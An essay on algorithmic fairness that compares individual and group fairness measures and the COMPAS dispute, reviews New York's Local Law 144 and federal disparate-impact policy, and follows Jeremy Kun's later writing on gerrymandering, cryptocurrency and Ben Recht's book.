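Suppose applicants are either strong or weak, and a strong one is 0.5 away from a weak one. In one group 20 percent are strong, and in the other 60 percent. To make the first group look like the second, 40 percent of its members would have to move a distance of 0.5, so the earthmover distance is 0.2. A bank can reach this limit by accepting every strong applicant and half of the weak ones, which gives acceptance rates of 60 and 80 percent.

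Suppose the bank must also achieve exact parity. Individual fairness requires all strong applicants to have the same chance, whatever their group, and likewise all weak ones. Because the groups contain different proportions of each, their overall rates can match only if strong and weak applicants also have the same chance. The bank must then use a lottery, much like the one in Kun's August article. But when the groups are close together by the chosen distance, individual fairness also produces near-parity. So the answer to Kun's question depends on the groups and on how one measures the distance between people.

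There is no generally accepted way to measure how similar two people are. Dwork and colleagues expected a regulator or a civil rights organisation to supply the distances, and admitted that justifying access to them was among the most challenging parts of their proposal. Researchers have since tried to learn distances from data or from panels of judges. *Is Fairness Truly Fair?* (2026) points out that an auditor also needs a tolerance, meaning how close two people must be to count as similar, and that most work leaves it vague or lets each method set its own. If two applicants are 0.08 apart, an auditor with a tolerance of 0.1 will compare their treatment and one with a tolerance of 0.05 will not, so the same classifier can pass one audit and fail the other.

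### Choosing a measure by context

Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argues that the two do not conflict in principle. Binns gives the example of a college whose applicants from group A have lower average SAT scores than those from group B. If the college believes that unjust obstacles explain the difference, it could require statistical parity, or it could use individual fairness with an adjusted distance. For example, if it judges that the obstacles lowered group A's scores by 100 points, it would treat an applicant from A with 1,500 as similar to one from B with 1,600. If the college believes instead that the difference comes from free choices, it could compare raw scores, or use a group measure such as calibration, which allows success rates to differ between groups.

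On this view, the real disagreement is about where the disparity comes from, and either kind of measure can express either belief. Binns reads the COMPAS dispute the same way, with equal false positive rates suiting someone who thinks the difference in base rates reflects injustice and calibration suiting someone who thinks it is benign.

Binns is right that a distance between people already contains a moral judgement. But the bound that Dwork and colleagues proved holds for any given distance, and adjusting the distance requires a number. A college that suspects some injustice but cannot say whether it is worth 30 points or 100 doesn't know whom to treat as similar. Binns concedes that agreeing on such assumptions is empirically and politically hard, and that a decision-maker may do better without machine learning.

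A tool's purpose can also narrow the choice. Chouldechova considers a sentencing rule that gives people flagged as high risk the longest permitted penalty and everyone else the shortest. Among people who would not reoffend, the average penalty then differs between the races by the difference in false positive rates times the difference between the two penalties. If the penalties are 20 and 10 months, ProPublica's rates imply that black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about 2.1 months more on average than white ones. This is a strong reason to care about false positives when a flag leads to punishment. A wrong flag does less harm if it leads to help, as with a tool that federal probation officers use to plan supervision, and the people the tool misses may then matter more.

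Calibration also has a practical justification. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that if the same score meant a higher risk for one race than for the other, a decision-maker would have an incentive to interpret it differently depending on race. Both arguments apply before a trial, when a judge relies on the score and a defendant may be locked up because of it, so context alone doesn't decide between ProPublica and Northpointe.

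### How close the measures can get

Another reply to the theorems is that fairness measures need not match exactly between groups. Kleinberg and colleagues anticipated this and proved that if their three conditions nearly hold, then the base rates must be nearly equal or prediction nearly perfect. This rules out very close agreement when base rates are far apart, but leaves some room for it when they are similar. If the base rates in the two-group example had been 22 and 20 percent, the false positive rates would have been 11.3 and 10 percent, a difference few people would challenge in court.

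COMPAS is a harder case, but even there a crude change has a large effect. Fish, Kun and Lelkes used random relabelling as a deliberately careless method to compare with their own. Suppose someone applied it to ProPublica's uncorrected counts, removing the flag from 15 percent of the black defendants who had one and adding it to 10 percent of the white defendants who did not. The average results would be as follows.

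| Measure | COMPAS, black / white | After random changes, black / white |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 45% / 23% | 38% / 31% |
| False negative rate | 28% / 48% | 39% / 43% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% / 59% | 63% / 54% |

The largest gap falls from 21 points to 9, and accuracy falls from 65 to 63 percent. No court should assign risk by coin toss, and separate cutoffs for each race would probably do better, though both methods treat defendants differently by race. But the example shows that the theorems allow a compromise with much smaller gaps than the tool Broward County was using. Whether a 9-point gap in predictive value is acceptable in exchange is again a question of judgement.

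### A formula in New York law

Kun wanted a definition of fairness first, and then proof. New York City has tried something like this for hiring software. Its Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, was the first law anywhere to require companies to carry out and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (2024). Every year an independent auditor must calculate impact ratios, which compare groups' selection rates as the four-fifths rule does. The audits cover only sex, race and ethnicity.

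The city avoided the conflict between measures by choosing one formula, but it did not say what result would be fair. The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists three duties: to have the audit done, to post a summary and to notify candidates. None requires a particular ratio, so an employer that posts a ratio of 0.6, well below four-fifths, has complied. The law also applies only where software substantially assists or replaces human discretion. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule a human judgement. An employer that weighs the score equally with an interview can fall outside the law.

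Enforcement was poor even within those limits. The New York State Comptroller audited the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection for the period from July 2023 to June 2025 and, in a report published in December 2025, called its enforcement "ineffective". Of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's 311 hotline, 75 percent never reached the department. The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same set. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that these concerned issues such as the auditors' independence, their data and methods, and whether companies had posted the results properly. They add that one test caller was told to complain to the employer supposedly breaking the law.

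The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It refused to study why so few people complained, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to investigate fully the violations the Comptroller had identified. It has since gained money, staff and a research division under a new commissioner, Sam Levine. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a warning to clients from the law firm WilmerHale, advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now.

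New York's experience shows that a precise formula achieves little without a threshold or an agency that checks the work. It doesn't refute Kun, because he asked for a proof of fairness, which is more than a published ratio.

### Federal policy since April 2025

A low ratio can still hurt an employer if someone uses it as evidence of disparate impact under another law. The federal government has been withdrawing from such cases. On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order making it US policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". According to the order, as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *President Trump Issues Executive Order Deprioritizing Disparate Impact Theory of Discrimination* (2025), such liability "all but requires" businesses to consider race and engage in racial balancing.

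According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), all agencies were to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority and reassess pending investigations, lawsuits and consent judgments that relied on the doctrine. The attorney general was also to repeal or amend the corresponding rules under Title VI, which forbids racial discrimination in federally funded programmes. Trump also asked the attorney general to determine whether federal authority overrides state rules on disparate impact, according to the National Association of Realtors' *Executive Order Targets Disparate Impact Liability*.

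Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and an executive order cannot repeal a statute. The Justice Department's opinion of June 2026 therefore reinterprets Title VII. Knappenberger (2026) reports in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* that the opinion makes it easier for employers to defend themselves and limits liability to practices that reflect "a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination". A plaintiff would also have to show that the practice itself, not an outside factor, caused the disparity.

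Both requirements would be hard to meet in the cases that worried Kun. If a hiring classifier picks up a proxy for race that nobody at the company chose or noticed, the company may not have intended to discriminate. The employer could also blame the disparity on differences between the applicants that existed before they applied. An impact ratio could measure the disparity, but under this reading of the law, its size alone would not make it unlawful.

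The law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson dispute that reading. They argue that the Justice Department mischaracterised how the standard of proof works and misinterpreted the text and purpose of Title VII. The abstract of their essay appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026).

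## From 2017 to 2026, when Kun wrote about mathematics in public decisions

Kun had planned a longer series of posts on fairness. In July 2015, in *What does it mean for an algorithm to be fair?*, he promised to explain why a useful definition is hard to find and to suggest how the designer of a predictive policing algorithm could stay accountable for its effects. In October, in *One definition of algorithmic fairness*, he promised a post on individual fairness. His fairness tag lists only those two posts. The absence of the promised posts is not evidence that he changed his mind, and he kept writing about mathematics in public decisions, beginning with electoral maps.

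### Measures of a fair map

In *Notes on Math and Gerrymandering* (2017), Kun reports on a Boston workshop that drew over 500 people, including mathematicians, lawyers and policy makers. Gerrymandering means drawing voting districts to win more seats for one party. In 1962 the Supreme Court opened the federal courts to complaints about districts, in a case from Tennessee, where one rural vote counted as much as about ten urban ones. By 2017 the Court still had no workable standard for when a map was too partisan. One speaker at the workshop said that people had proposed 60 metrics and the courts had rejected them all.

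A mapmaker can "pack" opponents into a few districts, which they win by far more than they need, and "crack" the rest across other districts, where they are safely outnumbered. Kun's example is Michigan, where voters were evenly split but Republicans, who redrew the map after the 2010 census, won 57 percent of the seats in the state House. Democrats won many of their districts with over 80 percent of the vote, while Republicans won some nearby ones with as little as 51 percent.

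The Supreme Court was about to hear a Wisconsin case, Gill v. Whitford, that relied on a measure called the efficiency gap. A vote counts as wasted if it goes to a losing candidate or to a winner who already has 50 percent. The gap is the difference between the two parties' wasted votes, divided by all votes cast.

Suppose a state has five districts of 100 voters, with 250 voters for each party, and party A draws the map. It packs 82 of B's voters into one district and puts 42 in each of the other four. B wins the first district, wasting 32 votes, and wastes all 168 of its votes elsewhere, for a total of 200. A wastes 18 votes in the first district and 8 in each of the four it wins, for a total of 50. The gap is (200 − 50)/500, or 30 percent, in A's favour.

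If 100 people vote in every district, a party's wasted votes equal its total votes minus 50 for each district it wins. The gap therefore depends only on the parties' total votes and seats. If a party with 60 percent of the vote wins six of ten seats, it wastes 600 − 300 = 300 votes and its rival wastes 400 − 200 = 200. That is a 10 percent gap against the larger party, even though both parties won seats in proportion to their votes.

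The gap also doesn't show why one party wastes more votes. Democrats cluster in cities, so even a neutral mapmaker might pack them into a few districts. Moon Duchin, a mathematician who helped organise the workshop, joked that "Democrats like to huddle for warmth". Statistical parity has a similar weakness, because a bank's approval rates don't show which applicants it chose or why.

Courts also ask whether a district is compact, a legal term with no concrete definition. Attempts to measure it run into the same problem as measuring a coastline, which gets longer as the measurements get finer. Kun reports that most scores can change by a factor of three with the resolution of the map. One common score is proportional to the district's area divided by the square of its perimeter, so if a finer map makes the boundary 1.7 times as long, the score falls to about a third. Duchin was working on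 a more rigorous measure based on curvature, but Kun wasn't sure how it connected to redistricting.

It is hard to write down the rules for a good map and have a computer find the best one. The country has 11 million census blocks, which makes the problem enormous, and the rules are vague. Mapmakers try to keep together "communities of interest", such as people who share a language or live in an area affected by wildfires, but they make exceptions, and nobody had worked out how to encode these communities and exceptions. Duchin listed five principles with legal standing, and Kun saw direct conflicts among them. For example, elections should be competitive, but states should also be governable.

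### What mathematicians can offer a court

Kun was more attracted to sampling, which doesn't require defining a fair map. An expert generates a large random sample of lawful, plausible maps and shows the court where the disputed map falls among them. If the disputed map gives one party eight of ten seats and almost none of the sampled maps do, the state's geography probably doesn't explain the result. Kun writes that without such a sample, "extremity" is "just an opinion".

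Producing the sample is hard. Researchers had tried Markov chain Monte Carlo, which repeatedly makes small random changes to a map until the resulting maps form a representative sample. Nobody knew how long that would take. Wendy Cho, who was developing a rival method, told Kun that existing work yielded about one map per hour of processor time. At that rate, a billion maps would take 1,000 processors 114 years. Cho's method ran on a supercomputer and was much faster. It could also produce one set of maps drawn for partisan advantage and another drawn without that aim. But there was almost no hope of proving that the maps were a random sample, which Kun thought would be a huge problem in litigation. His impression was that the more caveats a technique needed, the less likely a court would be to accept it.

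The workshop trained some participants to be expert witnesses, and in *Geometry v. Gerrymandering*, Duchin (2018) described mathematicians' work in court cases as a kind of forensics. Kun wrote that to be useful in court, the mathematics "must faithfully represent some set of values the court agrees with". His "lightly-informed opinion" was that judges were probably right to leave the policy to voters and legislatures. Mathematicians could still help with policy by supplying convincing arguments for reform.

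In Rucho v. Common Cause (2019), five of the nine justices held that federal courts cannot decide claims of partisan gerrymandering. The dissenters relied on samples of computer-drawn maps much like those Kun had described, so the better evidence was available by then, but it did not change the outcome. Scientific American's *Math Can't Solve Gerrymandering* (2024) argues more broadly that geometry is not enough without a fight against the values behind the practice.

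In 2015 Kun wanted a standard that did not depend on the court majority. Two years later he described mathematicians whose hopes rested on one undecided justice, Anthony Kennedy. This is a smaller change than it seems, because he had already accepted in October 2015 that society decides whom to protect and the designer then proves that the algorithm complies.

### Cryptocurrency and the transfer of power

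Kun's newsletter essay *Technology as Power Transfer* (2024) contains no mathematics. He wrote it for people who know the technical objections to cryptocurrency, such as slow transactions and wild price swings, but still think it would make the world better. Kun, who once worked at a Bitcoin startup, thinks an appeal to values might persuade them. He argues that if cryptocurrency replaced ordinary money, it would transfer power to technologically savvy people from everyone else.

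His example is someone buying sunglasses online. If the shop is a fraud, the buyer can usually get a refund through the card company and doesn't have to worry that the seller will drain their bank account. On a blockchain, a shared ledger with no bank behind it, the buyer might have to read the code that carries out the sale and hope that nobody else finds a flaw in it. People without the time or skill to check the code would have to trust someone who has both, and would lose the protection of a regulated, insured bank.

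In about 2018, Kun's father, who had designed planes and medical devices, asked him to buy some Ethereum. Kun agreed, but put the only copy of the key in a distant bank. His father could reach it there but would have needed expert help to use it. About a year later his father asked to cash out and made a small profit, and the price then rose much higher. The story illustrates dependence on experts well, but it is a poor warning about losses, because his father profited and would have made more by keeping the Ethereum.

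A defender of cryptocurrency could reply that governments might regulate the new intermediaries as they regulate banks. Such regulation would address much of Kun's objection, but it would also remove the freedom from government that attracts many of the people he is trying to persuade.

The essay partly answers a question that Kun had left open in 2015, about what technical people should do when they think the work is harmful. Some of his colleagues in cryptography take blockchain money for the sake of the mathematics. Kun says this "crosses an ethical line for me personally", but he doesn't think shaming them is productive. In *My next book will be "Practical Math for Programmers"* (2022), he had announced plans for an essay on the ethics of applying mathematics, and in April 2026 the book had not yet come out. He also put off discussing large language models until "next time", so his argument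 about power covers only cryptocurrency.

### Where Kun agrees with Recht

Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, published *The Irrational Decision* in March 2026, a history and critique of the idea that a rational decision is one that optimises some measurable benefit. According to Bultheel's (2026) review, Recht says computers strengthened that idea through optimisation, game theory, randomised experiments and statistical prediction.

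In his review of *The Irrational Decision* (2026), Kun largely agrees with Recht's core argument that people overuse mathematical methods and sometimes do harm with them. By Kun's summary, a problem suits a mathematical solution if its objective is unambiguous, measurable and stable over time, if somebody can express the problem as optimisation, and if the people with a stake in the result agree that a mathematical solution is good enough in practice. Moral values and expert judgement should drive other decisions, and people should keep the power to change rules that no longer serve them.

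Kun adds that meeting these conditions doesn't guarantee that computing power will solve the problem. He works on compilers, the programs that turn source code into code a machine can run. Their goals, such as speed and low memory use, are clear and measurable. But a compiler would take too long to search for the best version of a whole program, so engineers rely on rules of thumb.

Kun's main disagreement with Recht is about blame. The subtitle of Recht's book is "How We Gave Computers the Power to Choose for Us", but Kun finds that most of its examples of failure, in clinical trials and behavioural economics, could have happened with pencil and paper, and he calls computing "a sideshow". He blames people who use the language of rationality to justify their agendas, and sees a more obvious problem in "questionable economics, corrupted politics, and growth-at-any-cost business models". Recht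 traces regulatory hurdles in medicine to a rigid reliance on statistical tests. Kun defends aggressive regulation there, arguing that companies would otherwise cut corners to raise profits.

Kun also regrets that Recht mentions research on algorithmic fairness only briefly and, as he reads it, dismissively. In a footnote he points to work on predictive policing and predicting reoffending. He thinks these cases would have strengthened Recht's argument because they actually involve computers, and he says researchers in the field recognised the danger long ago.

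Kun doesn't mention his 2015 posts in the review, and how well it fits them depends on what he meant by "the mathematical essence of fairness". If he hoped for one formula that would settle what is fair, the conditions he now largely accepts are a serious obstacle. The COMPAS dispute doesn't meet them, because ProPublica and Northpointe had different objectives and neither accepted the other's as good enough. If he wanted a precise condition that people could prove things about, there is no conflict. Recht asks for an agreed, unambiguous objective before mathematics takes over, and Kun complained in 2015 that fairness didn't have one.

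### What a formula leaves out

In that footnote, Kun praises researchers including danah boyd, who helped write perhaps the strongest case against treating fairness as a mathematical property. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) object to abstraction, the programmer's habit of describing a system by its inputs and outputs and ignoring everything around it. They say fairness researchers examine the data and the classifier and leave out the court or company that uses them. But fairness is a property of courts and workplaces, so a guarantee about the classifier alone may mean little.

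Suppose a tool recommends detention for 300 of 1,000 black defendants and 300 of 1,000 white defendants, so it satisfies statistical parity exactly. Judges follow 90 percent of the detention recommendations for black defendants and 60 percent of those for white defendants, and release everyone else. They detain 27 percent of all the black defendants and 18 percent of all the white defendants, even though the proof that the tool satisfies parity was correct.

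Kun's formula can measure this result, giving a bias of 0.09 when applied to the judges' decisions instead of the tool's. But nobody could have proved in advance that the bias would be small without knowing how the judges would behave. The example therefore counts more against Kun's demand for a proof before deployment than against the definition he examined.

Selbst and colleagues also warn against applying one setting's definition to another, though programmers value reusable code. In his 2015 article for The Conversation, Kun had asked for a definition that worked in any setting. A hiring classifier and a bail tool may both give people one of two labels, but a mistake in hiring can deny someone an interview, while a mistake in a bail decision can keep someone in jail.

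Selbst and colleagues suggest that there may be no mathematical definition that validly describes fairness, a much stronger claim than Kun's remark that nobody had agreed on one. Part of their reasoning is that the legality of a decision can depend on procedure, even when the outcome is the same. An employer who fires someone because of race breaks the law, but may lawfully fire the same person for another reason. Context also matters, because we need to know a society to tell which distinctions between people are wrongful. And citizens dispute and revise what fairness means, which Selbst and colleagues think is hard to reconcile with writing a definition into code.

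The point about procedure is a good objection to statistical parity, which compares only outcomes. The point about revision is weaker, since a programmer can change a threshold faster than Congress can amend a statute. We should worry more about somebody choosing the threshold in private, which Selbst and colleagues also object to.

They don't want researchers to abandon mathematics. They say designers should first ask whether to build a tool at all. A place that wants to detain fewer people before trial could instead make release the default for nonviolent charges. If the law requires a tool, defence lawyers should have a formal way to contest a score. Designers should also expect people to react to the tool. COMPAS relied partly on a questionnaire that asked how many of a defendant's friends had been arrested, which gives defendants an obvious reason to lie.

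### Useful work for mathematics

In *Roles for Computing in Social Change* (2019), Abebe, Barocas and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They note that equalising college offers between groups could replace the harder work of improving high schools in poor neighbourhoods. But they think formal work can still help. Two of them, Kleinberg and Raghavan, had helped prove the 2016 theorem about risk scores.

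One use of fairness definitions is to diagnose problems, and Abebe and colleagues see them mainly as diagnostic tools. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that commercial face-analysis systems did much worse on women and people with darker skin. Microsoft and IBM then reported improvements, and further research and campaigning led some governments to restrict facial recognition. But people may start treating the measurement as the goal, as with employers who enforce the four-fifths rule strictly but sometimes overlook other discrimination.

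Formal work can also make officials state what they want. Suppose a city can subsidise one of two families. The money would cut the first family's risk of ruin from 90 to 80 percent, or the second's from 50 to 10 percent. The city should help the second family if it wants as few ruined families as possible, but the first if it wants to protect whoever is worst off. Abebe and colleagues cite work in which two such goals, both defensible, sometimes lead to exactly opposite rankings of households.

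This partly answers Selbst and colleagues, because a vague standard can hide a choice that a formula opens to challenge. For example, many pretrial tools predict whether a defendant will miss a court date, so they treat someone without transport much like someone who plans to flee. Critics can attack that choice because the designers had to make it explicit. This answer holds only if the public can see the formula and has some say in it, and Abebe and colleagues admit that this often isn't so.

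A third role is to show what technology cannot do, as the 2016 theorem did for risk scores. Experts also told US immigration authorities that no computational method could reliably judge whether a visa applicant would contribute to society, and the authorities later dropped their plan to use one. But this approach can backfire. If critics object only that a police face-recognition system is inaccurate, the police may get a more accurate one, which could be worse for the people they watch.

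Kun's own work is mostly diagnosis. His short program measured the bias in the census labels, and the resilience test he developed with Fish and Lelkes identifies algorithms that fail to recover from known discrimination. His demand for a definition belongs to the second role, and his October 2015 post partly fills that role by stating explicitly what parity requires and ignores. He points out a limit of technology when he replies to people who say that "equations can't be racist," although he didn't prove an impossibility theorem. The shifted decision boundary fits none of these roles because it is a repair, the kind of work Selbst and colleagues are most suspicious of.

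Abebe and colleagues describe another role, in which computing draws attention to an older problem. Virginia Eubanks, for example, reached more readers with a book about the software that administers poverty programmes than she might have with one about poverty. Kun complains that Recht does something similar and treats computing as "largely a rhetorical proxy" for formal rules in general. He guesses that Recht chose the subject to reach readers who love computers and would ignore a direct attack on business and politics. Abebe and colleagues recommend the tactic for much the same reason, but they warn that computing can become a scapegoat for injustices that began long before it.
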